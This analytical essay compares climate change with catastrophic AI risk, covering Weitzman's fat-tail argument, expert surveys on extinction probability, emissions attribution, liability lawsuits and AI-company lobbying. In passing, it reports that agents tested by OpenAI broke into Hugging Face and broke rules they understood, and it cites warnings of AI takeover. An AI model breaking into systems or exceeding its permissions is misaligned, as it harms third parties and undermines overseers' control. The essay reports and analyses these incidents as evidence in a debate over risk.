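The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that not knowing the worst case is a reason for more caution. He was concerned with fat-tailed probability distributions, in which extreme outcomes are unlikely but much more likely than in a bell curve. An outcome with a one-in-a-billion chance under a bell curve can have a one-in-two-hundred chance under a fat-tailed curve that looks much the same in the middle.

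Climate sensitivity has a tail of this kind for a physical reason. Doubling carbon dioxide would warm the Earth by about 1.2 °C if nothing else changed, and feedbacks raise this to 1.2/(1 − f), where f is their combined strength. The warming is 3 °C if f is 0.6, 6 °C if f is 0.8, and 12 °C if f is 0.9. Underestimating f slightly can therefore mean underestimating the warming by a lot. Weitzman added a statistical reason, that anyone estimating the spread of a distribution from limited data should give more weight to extremes than a bell curve does.

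Weitzman then combined the tail with a standard assumption in economics, that a small additional loss hurts people more the poorer they already are. Under his assumptions, as outcomes get more extreme, the harm grows faster than the probability shrinks, so the expected loss is infinite. He then put a limit on how bad the worst outcome could be, and showed that the answer depends mostly on where that limit is set. He did not conclude that the world should spend everything it has on preventing climate change. Nordhaus replied that the infinite result holds only under special conditions, and that societies do not spend without limit on every tiny chance of disaster.

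Weitzman included "runaway computer systems" in a short list of other possible catastrophes, and thought each might need its own assessment of how probable the extreme outcomes were. Scientists could make such an assessment for climate. Weitzman read the research of the time as leaving about a 5 per cent chance that climate sensitivity was above 7 °C. Because scientists could measure the climate, they gathered better evidence on clouds, past climates and recent warming, which made extreme values less probable. By 2021 the IPCC judged the sensitivity very likely to lie between 2 and 5 °C.

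For AI the probabilities are guesses, and their average can depend almost entirely on the weight given to the most pessimistic one. Suppose someone gives 90 per cent weight to an optimist who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million, and 10 per cent to a pessimist who puts it at one in ten. The average is 1 per cent, and nearly all of it comes from the pessimist. Cutting the pessimist's weight to 1 per cent lowers the average to about one in a thousand. No measurement fixes that weight, so anyone who imagines a bad enough disaster can demand almost any sacrifice to prevent it. The same argument can be made against stopping AI, which might forgo a cure for a future pandemic or leave the field to less careful developers, and either of these also carries a small chance of disaster.

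A weaker argument still holds. A probability is not low just because it is unknown, and where a mistake might be permanent, it is worth spending money on information and on cheap, reversible precautions. This argument easily justifies independent access to AI systems and better monitoring of agents. Halting all development, or spending a tenth of the world's income on safety, would need evidence about the probability itself. The case for concern is also stronger for AI than for a purely invented catastrophe, because agents have already broken rules they understood. That is a reason to take the possibility of an AI catastrophe seriously, though it does not show how likely one is.

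### Is AI the more "incalculable" risk?

Beck applied the word "incalculable" to whole dangers, but it better describes particular links in the chain from cause to harm. Arrhenius calculated the warming from carbon dioxide in 1896, ninety years before Beck's book. A defender of Beck could answer that he meant the probability of the consequences, and it is true that Arrhenius calculated only a temperature. On that reading, climate change is incalculable from the point where warming causes damage.

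AI fits the label better because its risk becomes incalculable much earlier, somewhere between a model's test scores and how it behaves in the world. Climate science began with a calculation that later measurements could test, whereas AI researchers are looking for a theory to fit incidents that have already happened. Such a theory could explain the incidents of 2026 even if it were wrong, so its first real test will be how well it predicts later ones.

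A risk labelled incalculable can become calculable. Beck's own example was nuclear power, and engineers had already been making rough estimates of the odds of a meltdown for eleven years when his book appeared. If the gap in ability between an AI system and its overseers turned out to predict failures of control inside real companies, part of AI risk would become calculable too. The calculated danger might be larger or smaller than people now fear.

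## How far do the experts agree, and what does their concern prove?

Climate scientists agree almost unanimously that people are warming the planet, but AI researchers disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gives the extremes: the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the probability at 99 per cent, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, puts it at effectively zero. The climate figures show what share of scientists or papers accept something that has already happened, while the AI figures are estimates of how likely something is to happen, so a 97 per cent consensus cannot be compared directly with a 5 per cent risk.

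### How researchers measured the climate consensus

The historian of science Naomi Oreskes published the first well-known count in 2004. She read the abstracts of 928 papers from 1993 to 2003 that a database listed under "global climate change", and checked whether they accepted the IPCC's conclusion that greenhouse gases had probably caused most of the warming of the previous fifty years. Three-quarters did, openly or by implication. The rest dealt with methods or ancient climates and took no position, and none disagreed. The social scientist Benny Peiser said he had found 34 abstracts that doubted or rejected the conclusion, but he later withdrew the criticism. A fairer objection is that Oreskes counted papers as accepting the conclusion if they merely studied the effects of warming or ways to limit it.

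In 2013 John Cook and colleagues rated 11,944 abstracts from 1991 to 2011 on whether people are causing global warming. About two-thirds took no position. Of the roughly 4,000 that took one, 97.1 per cent agreed that people are causing it. Cook's team also asked authors to rate their own full papers. Only 14 per cent replied, but their ratings gave almost the same result, 97.2 per cent.

Volunteers from a website devoted to rebutting climate sceptics rated the abstracts, and many of the ratings required judgement. David Legates and colleagues objected that only 41 of the abstracts explicitly said people had caused most of the warming. That is a real limitation, because most of the 97 per cent had endorsed a looser statement. The economist Richard Tol attacked the sampling and the ratings, but wrote that he had no doubt the literature overwhelmingly supports a human cause.

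Mark Lynas and colleagues updated the work in 2021. They drew 3,000 papers at random from the 88,125 on climate published since 2012 and discarded 282 as irrelevant. Only four of the remaining 2,718 were sceptical, which gives a consensus above 99 per cent. This figure counts papers that took no position as agreeing. Lynas's team argued that scientists stop restating what everyone in their field accepts. Excluding those papers still gives about 99.5 per cent.

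None of these studies measured agreement on whether climate change will be catastrophic, so the 97 per cent figure does not support a forecast of collapse. Climate scientists differ much more about the future, partly because it depends on politics. When *The Guardian* asked senior IPCC authors in 2024 how much the world would warm, 380 of 843 replied. About three-quarters of those who replied expected at least 2.5 °C, and 6 per cent thought the world would stay within 1.5 °C.

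### What AI researchers said in 2023 and 2024

The best-known AI survey is now mainly of historical interest. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023, all of whom had published in leading AI journals or conferences. On one question, about the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", the median answer was 5 per cent. The mean was 16.2 per cent, because some people gave very high figures. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Yet 68 per cent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

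The dates depended heavily on the question's wording. Respondents gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but they put the same odds on machines being able to do every occupation only by 2116. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The estimates of extinction risk varied less, with a median of 5 or 10 per cent in every version of the question, but every version asked for a percentage. When the researchers who ran a 2022 forecasting tournament asked members of the public for odds instead, and gave examples of rare events, the typical estimate of extinction risk fell more than a thousandfold.

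About 15 per cent of the researchers Grace's team contacted took part. Critics suspect that worried people were more likely to take part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined because he thought the questions promoted the idea of an existential threat. AI Impacts, the group that ran the survey, replies in its *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 per cent. This is a good answer to the charge of bias, but it also means that many people reached that figure without much thought.

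A survey in summer 2024 seemed to find the opposite. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked researchers to name their biggest worry. Only 3 per cent named existential risk, and another 4 per cent named alignment and control. Malicious use came first with 11 per cent. O'Donovan's team argues that questions about probability hide how varied and uncertain researchers' views are. The team invited 99,516 people and analysed 4,260 replies, about 4 per cent, so its sample may be unrepresentative too.

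The two surveys are compatible. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent and still worry more about fake news, which is already here. Researchers answer the open question with whatever is on their minds, and they estimate the probability of extinction when somebody asks them to.

### Expert panels in 2025 and 2026

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 272 specialists in three rounds between September and November 2025. Between rounds, the specialists saw one another's ratings and reasons and could change their answers. They gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies carried on as before. The highest figure was 21.5 per cent, for dangerous capabilities, and the figure for misalignment was about 17 per cent. But "catastrophe"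 could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of 100 billion dollars, and such a loss is far short of extinction. Of the invited experts whose replies the team could track, 20 per cent completed the survey.

Experts gave much lower figures for a much worse event in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a series of regular surveys. In May and June 2026, they estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a median estimate of 2 per cent if AI progress is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid.

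| Who answered | Event | Typical estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, at any time | 5% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI risk specialists, late 2025 | A million deaths or a $100 billion loss from dangerous capabilities, within five years | 21.5% (mean) |
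| AI experts, mid-2026 | More than a tenth of humanity killed, by 2100 | 2% (slow progress) to 10% (rapid) |

Much, but not all, of the apparent disagreement comes from asking about different events. The 2026 panel also considered a smaller disaster that kills at least 50 people or does 100 billion dollars of damage. Its experts gave this a 62 per cent chance by 2050 and, if it happened at all, a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031, which together imply roughly a 16 per cent chance by 2031. Saeri's specialists gave a higher figure to a single kind of risk, even though their definition required far more deaths. They rated only the risks they specialised in, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their peers.

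The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard is an extreme case of such selection. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's median estimate of the probability of extinction or disempowerment was about 50 per cent before the event, ten times that of Grace's researchers.

Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. Someone could support this policy even if they thought catastrophe unlikely, because the stakes are so high.

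Signatures are weaker evidence of expert agreement than surveys. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that AI development might accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems. That many signatures show that the concern is common inside the industry, but they don't show how many of the signers' colleagues disagree. More than 31,000 Americans with science degrees signed a petition denying that greenhouse gases threaten the climate, but they did not represent the views of climate scientists.

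### Who counts as an expert?

In climate science, agreement rises with expertise. Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman asked earth scientists in 2009 whether human activity significantly changes global temperature. About 82 per cent of all respondents said yes, compared with 75 of the 77 climate specialists (97 per cent) who were actively publishing on the subject.

The specialists on AI catastrophe are harder to identify. People who build language models know how the models learn and fail, but forecasting what the models will do to the world by 2100 also requires knowledge of economics, war, computer security and politics. Grace and colleagues say that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting it. In 2023 the respondents gave AI an even chance of solving a famous mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. An AI-assisted proof of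 one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Riemann hypothesis, came in November 2026.

Superforecasters, by contrast, predict well but usually have no special knowledge of AI. In the 2022 tournament, as Mandel (2023) recounts in *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception*, AI experts put the risk of extinction about eight times higher than superforecasters did. The superforecasters' better record doesn't settle which group is right, because they earned it on short-range questions and did worse than the AI experts in Todd's scoring of recent AI forecasts. The two groups have since moved closer on the pace of AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from spring 2026, the experts' median date for AI that outperforms most professionals at desk work was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

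AI safety researchers are a third possible group of experts. *Why do Experts Disagree*, a survey of 111 AI experts, found that those who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried. Only about a fifth of those surveyed had heard of "instrumental convergence", the name for Omohundro's argument that most goals give a system reason to seek resources. This looks like the pattern in climate science, but it could also arise because people who find the danger plausible are more likely to study it, as a reader's comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* points out. People may go into climate science because they are worried too, but measurements can correct their beliefs about warming, while nothing yet does the same for beliefs about extinction.

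It makes sense to ask each group about what it knows. Engineers can judge whether a company's monitoring works, and forecasters can predict next year's incidents and learn from their mistakes.

### The warnings and the dissenters

The most prominent warnings have become more urgent. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. Geoffrey Hinton said at the same event that superintelligence is closer than expected and that people do not know how to keep it under control (Forbes Australia, "'Sock puppets': the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell...", reporting both statements). In September, a leading Anthropic researcher had put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10%, after a colleague resigned over similar concerns (CBS News,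 "Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'").

LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but he disagrees with both of them. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that the human desire to dominate comes from evolution, and that a machine can be intelligent without it. Andrew Ng, another prominent AI researcher, reputedly compared worrying about existential risk from AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) quotes LeCun's view that general intelligence would take "years, maybe decades". It also cites a survey of 475 AI researchers, 76 per cent of whom thought that enlarging current systems was unlikely to produce general intelligence.

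Some of these arguments have held up better than others. Ng's comparison, usually dated to 2015, depended on the danger being remote, and AI has improved much faster than most experts expected. LeCun and Zador's point about domination still has force, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face showed no wish to rule anyone. But those agents did a good deal of damage anyway, and Omohundro's argument does not depend on AI wanting to dominate.

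Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, argue in *But experts don't all agree about the risks!* that the dissent should not reassure anyone. They see it as a sign of an immature field, because experts in a mature technical field do not disagree this much about how their machines work. They say immaturity is usually a sign of safety, since physicists who were still arguing about the nature of matter could not build an atomic bomb. But AI companies, they argue, can build ever more powerful systems without understanding them.

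Yudkowsky and Soares are right that disagreement among experts doesn't prove AI is safe. But experts in an immature field would disagree however large or small the danger was, so their disagreement is hardly evidence either way. The field's immaturity should also lower confidence in the most alarming predictions. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that disagreement doesn't establish their thesis, and they advise readers to judge the arguments for themselves.

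Argument alone does not seem to bring the two sides together. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 participants tried to find out why they disagreed. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. Neither group moved far towards the other. They also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but expected one of the best they found to narrow the gap by only about a twentieth.

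### Public opinion

Most Americans are concerned about both AI and climate change. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five American polls from 2026 in which 55 to 77 per cent of adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down, though each poll used different wording. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that in September about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. In surveys by Yale and George Mason universities in 2024 and 2025, about seven in ten Americans thought the world was warming, and six in ten thought human activity was the main cause. Only about one in five knew that over 90 per cent of climate scientists agree that human-caused warming is happening.

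### From expert concern to real danger

People sometimes argue that experts' concern about AI is probably justified because experts worried about the climate for decades and were right. Expert concern is evidence of danger, but how strong that evidence is depends on how much more often experts worry about real hazards than about false ones, and on how likely the danger seemed beforehand.

The following example is only an illustration, and all its numbers are invented. Suppose that of 1,000 suspected hazards, 100 are real and 900 are not, so that any one of them has a 10 per cent chance of being real. Suppose also that long-running expert concern is three times as likely for a real hazard as for a false one, arising in 60 per cent of the real cases and 20 per cent of the false ones. Experts would then worry about 60 real hazards and 180 false ones. A hazard that worries them has a probability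 of 60/240, or 25 per cent, of being real. The same calculation in one line is:

(0.10 × 3) / (0.10 × 3 + 0.90 × 1) = 0.25

In this example, the experts' concern raises the probability that the hazard is real from 10 to 25 per cent, so it is still probably not real. If experts were ten times as likely to worry about real hazards as about false ones, the probability would rise to 53 per cent. If they worried about both equally often, it would stay at 10 per cent. Even a probability of 25 per cent could justify a great deal of precaution, depending on the harm and the cost of preventing it.

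The example of climate change can't be used to work out how often expert warnings prove right. People usually choose it for comparison partly because its warnings did prove right, and choosing a case for that reason makes experts look reliable. Someone choosing in the early 1970s might have picked the biologist Paul Ehrlich's warning that hundreds of millions of people would soon starve, which did not come true. Nuclear power and genetically modified crops may also be counterexamples, though this is disputed. Some scientists worried about each for decades, but many specialists now think the danger was much smaller than the critics feared.

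A fair test would list every serious expert warning made before some date and then check what happened. Steffen Foss Hansen and colleagues did a related study in 2007 of 88 cases that critics had called false alarms about health or the environment. They judged only four to be clear false alarms, and classed many of the others as real risks or as still unsettled. This suggests that people exaggerate how often experts raise false alarms. But the cases mostly involved ordinary hazards such as chemicals, and none concerned human extinction. Warnings that people act on are also hard to judge, because the warning may have prevented the disaster.

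The number of worried experts can also mislead. A thousand researchers who have read the same few books do not provide a thousand independent pieces of evidence. Climate scientists reached their conclusion from separate sources, including thermometers, satellites and the carbon in tree rings. Many AI researchers became more worried because of the incidents of 2026, so their added worry is not further evidence for anyone who has already taken those incidents into account.

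## Who is responsible for the risk, and how have the companies responded?

Billions of people burn fossil fuels, but more than half of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement comes from the products of 32 companies, and scientists can now estimate how much warming each producer has caused. Far fewer companies build advanced AI, so it should be easier to say who is responsible for its effects. Oil companies cast doubt on warming that their own scientists had predicted, whereas the heads of several AI companies have said that AI could lead to human extinction but have continued to build it.

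### Organised irresponsibility

Beck argued in 1986 that when chemicals poison farmland, nearly everyone involved can blame somebody else. Farmers spread the chemicals, but European farm policy pushed them to overproduce. Manufacturers sold the chemicals under licence, and officials issued the licences with the support of scientists. Beck concluded that "everyone is cause and effect, and thus non-cause".

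Two years later he called this "organised irresponsibility", meaning that people produce a danger together in a way that lets each of them avoid answering for it. The American sociologist C. Wright Mills had used the phrase in 1951 for the anonymous power of large organisations, as Galantino (2022) notes in *Organised Irresponsibility in the Post-Truth Era*. Galantino separates two requirements of responsibility, that someone can trace a harm to whoever caused it and that whoever caused it has to answer for it.

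In his 2006 lecture, Beck said that nobody can reliably assign causes where chains of effect are long. A few years later, in *Critical Theory of World Risk Society*, he wrote instead that responsibilities "can indeed be assigned" but are spread over business, science and politics, so that responsibility and impunity exist side by side. Research since then has weakened his claim about causes far more than his claim about impunity.

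Climate change once seemed to support both claims. The exhaust from one car mixes with everyone else's, and the heatwave it contributes to may come decades later on another continent. No single driver makes a measurable difference.

### Tracing warming to producers

Richard Heede of the Climate Accountability Institute attributed emissions to the producers of fossil fuels and cement instead of their users. His Carbon Majors database, first released in 2013, calculates each large producer's emissions by multiplying the amounts of oil, gas, coal and cement it reports by the carbon released per unit. According to InfluenceMap's *Carbon Majors 2024 Data Update*, 178 producers account for 70 per cent of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement since 1750, and 22 of them account for over a third. The well-known Western oil companies are no longer the largest emitters. In 2024, governments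 owned all or most of each of the ten largest, with Saudi Aramco first.

Nearly nine-tenths of the emissions in the database come from customers burning the fuel. Assigning those emissions to the producer is a choice, and it would be equally correct to assign them to the driver, the power station or the country. The database identifies who produced the carbon, but that is not enough to establish who is to blame.

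In *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, Callahan and Mankin (2025) went beyond production to estimate the damage caused by individual companies' emissions. They ran a simple climate model more than a thousand times with all the world's emissions, and then again without one company's carbon dioxide and methane. Without Chevron's emissions, the modelled global temperature in 2020 was about 0.025 °C lower. They then estimated how much a company's contribution to warming had heated the five hottest days of the year in each region, and used the past relationship between extreme heat and economic growth to estimate how much income the extra heat had cost.

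Extreme heat caused by the emissions of 111 producers cost the world economy an estimated $28 trillion between 1991 and 2020, with a 90 per cent range of $12 trillion to $49 trillion. Chevron's share was $1.98 trillion, with a range of $0.79 trillion to $3.57 trillion. Tropical regions lost the most, though they have done least to cause the warming. The amount a producer would owe also depends on the year from which a court counts emissions, and no measurement can show which year is fair. A producer of 5 per cent of the world's emissions would owe $4.2 trillion if the court counted from 1850. It would owe $3.3 trillion from 1977, when Exxon made its first successful projection of global warming, and $2.5 trillion from 1990.

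Callahan and Mankin declare the scientific case for climate liability "closed". That is reasonable for the warming, but the step from heat to lost income relies on a kind of damage estimate that economists still dispute. For single events, the uncertainty can be larger than the estimate itself. Their range for the economic effect of Chevron's contribution to the 2010 Russian heatwave runs from a gain of $1 billion to a loss of $7.7 billion.

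Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors*, analysed only the heat, so their results don't depend on economics. They took 213 heatwaves from an international disaster database covering 2000 to 2023. For each, they fitted a statistical curve relating the probability of such heat to the global temperature. Climate change had made all 213 more likely. The typical heatwave of the 2010s was about 200 times more likely than it would have been in the late nineteenth century. They then used a climate model to work out how much warming each of 180 producers had caused. Together, those producers accounted for about half of the heatwaves' added intensity.

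Even the smallest producer, a coal company called Elgaugol, had emitted enough to make 16 of the heatwaves at least 10,000 times more likely. The multiplier is so large because such heat used to be so rare. If an event once had a one-in-a-billion chance of happening in a given year, making it 10,000 times more likely raises the chance to only one in 100,000. The largest multipliers are also the least certain because, as Scientific American points out, the most extreme heatwaves are statistically rare. The disaster database also has gaps, and only nine of the 226 heatwaves it listed were in Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean.

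These weaknesses cast more doubt on how much each producer contributed than on whether it contributed. For heat, at least, researchers can now trace harm back to emitters.

### Causes without compensation

A person who sues over an injury must usually show that it would not have happened without the defendant's actions. Callahan and Mankin designed their calculation to meet this test, but judges have been slow to award money. Insurance Journal's *Scientists Tally Oil Majors' Climate Damage With Eye to Legal Liability* (May 2025) reported that only a small fraction of climate lawsuits had succeeded anywhere, and that none of those had led to liability damages. In the same month, a German court dismissed a claim by Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer who wanted the energy company RWE to help pay for protection against a swollen glacial lake. The judges accepted that an emitter could in principle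 be liable for harm on the other side of the world, but they thought the danger to Lliuya's house was too small.

New York and Vermont have passed laws that charge large fossil fuel producers according to their past emissions, to try to avoid having to prove who caused which flood. New York's law requires them to pay a total of $75 billion.

The International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, considered governments rather than companies. In a unanimous advisory opinion of 23 July 2025, summarised in Carbon Brief's *ICJ*, the judges said that a state's production and consumption of fossil fuels may be a wrongful act. ASIL, the American Society of International Law, explains that the wrong is breaching an obligation, not emitting as such. The judges also found that scientists can determine each state's total contribution to emissions. Their opinion removes one of the excuses in Beck's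 farming example. According to a passage quoted in ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025), a government cannot simply blame private companies, because it may be responsible for failing to regulate them.

The judges were more cautious about compensation. HSF Kramer's *Defining state obligations in a warming world* explains that a state seeking reparations must show a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the damage. It has to link the event to climate change, and then link the damage to a particular state or group of states. The judges refused to presume this causal link, but they also rejected the argument that climate change is too diffuse for it to be proved. Foster (2025), a law professor in Auckland, thinks they outlined a way to prove it. The opinion is not legally binding (*Climate justice*, 2025), so its effect depends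 largely on how other courts interpret it.

Beck's later account therefore fits climate change better than his lecture does. People can increasingly say how much each party contributed, but those parties still rarely pay.

### A few makers and a billion users

*Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate campaigner, contrasts the billions of people who emit greenhouse gases with the handful of companies at the front of AI, and suggests that AI may be the easier problem for that reason. The comparison is a little unfair because it sets the users of fuel against the makers of AI, which also has more than a billion users. Comparing makers in both cases would set a few dozen fuel companies against a handful of AI companies.

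A few governments could restrict the supply of AI chips, whereas a government that wants to restrict coal has to deal with mines and power stations in dozens of countries. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. The strongest public models also come from just three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

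AI developers also have more control over the harm than oil companies do. An oil company can sell less petrol, but it can't sell petrol that burns without releasing carbon dioxide. An AI developer decides how to train a model, how to test it and when to release it, and these decisions change how the model behaves. On this point, the case for holding the maker responsible is stronger for AI than for oil.

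Responsibility for the break-in at Hugging Face was about as easy to assign as it can be in such a case, because the models, the test and the reduced safeguards were all OpenAI's, and the agents left written records. More people share responsibility once a developer releases a model. Another company may build it into a product and connect it to customers' accounts, and users then give it instructions. If the weights are public, anyone can remove the safeguards and run the model on a rented computer, where the developer can neither monitor nor stop it. Any of these people could argue, like Beck's farmers, that the harm also depended on what someone else did.

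AI companies also use competition as an excuse, often arguing that if they stopped, less careful rivals would overtake them. Beck described a similar problem in the global financial markets, where he wrote that no player was powerful enough to change the direction of the flows. The excuse is less convincing from an AI company than from a bank or a motorist, because there are only three leading AI companies. If one slowed down, the others would notice, and three companies could agree on limits far more easily than billions of drivers could, provided that competition law let them. But there may not always be so few. The campaigner's essay quotes researchers at GovAI, an institute that studies AI policy, who warn that controlling which systems people build becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

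Some critics think that the way experts define AI already excuses its makers from responsibility. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the official definition through four documents. In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, described systems "designed to operate" with some autonomy and given "human-defined objectives". It dropped both phrases in 2023, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 restored only the idea of design. In July 2026 the UN panel described "machine systems that, broadly speaking, perceive, learn and act". Its definition mentions neither designers nor objectives, and Salvaggio fears that policies based on it will also leave them out.

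He is right about the wording, and the omission is odd in a report that elsewhere, as he acknowledges, traces harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment. But there was a good reason to drop "human-defined objectives". Nobody at OpenAI gave the agents the objective of breaking into another company, and a definition limited to goals that people chose would exclude misalignment. A definition also doesn't settle who is liable. The EU's definition doesn't name developers either, but other articles of the AI Act impose duties on the "providers" who develop systems and the "deployers" who use them.

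### Suing an AI company

Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. "Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI" (Tech Policy Press, October 2026) reports that they accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies.

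In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI after their 16-year-old son, who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT, killed himself. Identifying the defendant did not require a climate model, but the cause of the harm was still disputed. OpenAI argued in court that his own misuse of the product had caused or contributed to it. This argument shifts blame from the maker to the user, as an oil company does when it blames motorists for emissions.

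The states avoid part of this dispute by suing over what OpenAI told the public, because a state can usually prove deceptive marketing without proving what caused each injury. Similarly, Callahan and Mankin note that some climate lawsuits target alleged disinformation by oil companies rather than the emissions.

Judges have been willing to consider claims that trace a harm back to AI companies. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother proceed with a suit against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide. The judge also kept Google in the case, because the mother alleged that Google had helped develop the technology. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided who was at fault.

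The European Union has made such claims easier to bring. Its revised rules on product liability, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, cover software, including AI. A judge can presume that a defect caused the harm if the product is so complex that the victim would have excessive difficulty proving it. The International Court of Justice refused to make this kind of presumption for the climate. The EU rules exempt free software supplied outside a business, so they may not cover some open-weight models.

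Lawsuits work only after the harm, and only if the defendant can pay. The damage that Callahan and Mankin attribute to Chevron is several times what the company is worth, and the damage from an AI catastrophe could exceed its developer's wealth by far more. In 2024 Gabriel Weil, an American legal scholar, proposed a partial remedy: courts would award punitive damages for smaller accidents that might easily have been much worse, so that companies start paying for the risk before any catastrophe. Under his proposal, OpenAI could owe much more for the break-in at Hugging Face than the harm it did.

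### What the oil companies knew

Exxon's scientists forecast global warming about as well as scientists at universities and government agencies did. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared the company's known projections from 1977 to 2003 with the warming that occurred. Between 63 and 83 per cent were accurate, depending on the method of comparison. On average, Exxon's scientists projected 0.20 ± 0.04 °C of warming per decade, much the same as the other scientists. They also expected human-caused warming to become detectable around 2000, and they correctly dismissed the idea of a coming ice age.

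The company's managers said something else in public. In 1997 Exxon's chief executive, Lee Raymond, told an oil conference in Beijing that the Earth was cooler than it had been twenty years earlier. The next year a group convened by the American Petroleum Institute, with an Exxon representative among its members, drew up a plan to influence public opinion. The group defined victory as the point when average citizens recognised "uncertainties in climate science".

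Beck had described such tactics in 1986, when he wrote that accused industries were setting up a "counter-science" to refute the charges and find other causes and culprits. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway traced the method to the tobacco companies. A tobacco executive wrote in 1969, "Doubt is our product." The companies could delay regulation by keeping the question open, without having to prove that cigarettes were safe. Some of the same scientists later cast doubt on acid rain, ozone depletion and global warming. One of them, the physicist Frederick Seitz, had helped a tobacco company distribute research money and later promoted the petition of American science graduates against the climate warnings.

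ExxonMobil denies misleading anyone. Its scientists did publish many of their findings in journals, and in 2019 a New York judge rejected the state's claim that the company had deceived investors about the future cost of climate rules. But publishing findings in specialist journals is a poor defence when the chief executive tells the public the opposite.

### Warnings from the companies that build AI

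Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed the May 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Oil executives in the 1980s signed no comparable statement about climate change.

Their companies continued to compete, and some of the industry's lobbying contradicted the warnings. In May 2023 Altman told US senators that a government agency should license the most capable models. A month later *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken the AI Act. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". That August a political fund launched with more than $100 million to oppose strict regulation of AI. Its backers included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

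Anthropic has mostly lobbied for AI regulation. It endorsed a 2025 California law that requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

Many people suspect that the warnings are a sales technique. Salvaggio calls them free advertising, because they imply that the product is powerful enough to end the world. In 2023 Marc Andreessen, the co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, called the alarm about AI a moral panic. He compared company heads who ask for regulation to the bootleggers who profited from Prohibition, because licences would keep out smaller competitors. Andreessen has a financial interest too, since his firm invests in companies that regulation would burden.

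In other ways the warnings go against the companies' interests. They invite regulation and may frighten customers. They would also help anyone who sued later, because a company can't easily claim it didn't foresee a danger it had described in public. Altman had no AI model to advertise in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, when he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Hinton and Bengio give similar warnings, and neither runs a company that sells AI models.

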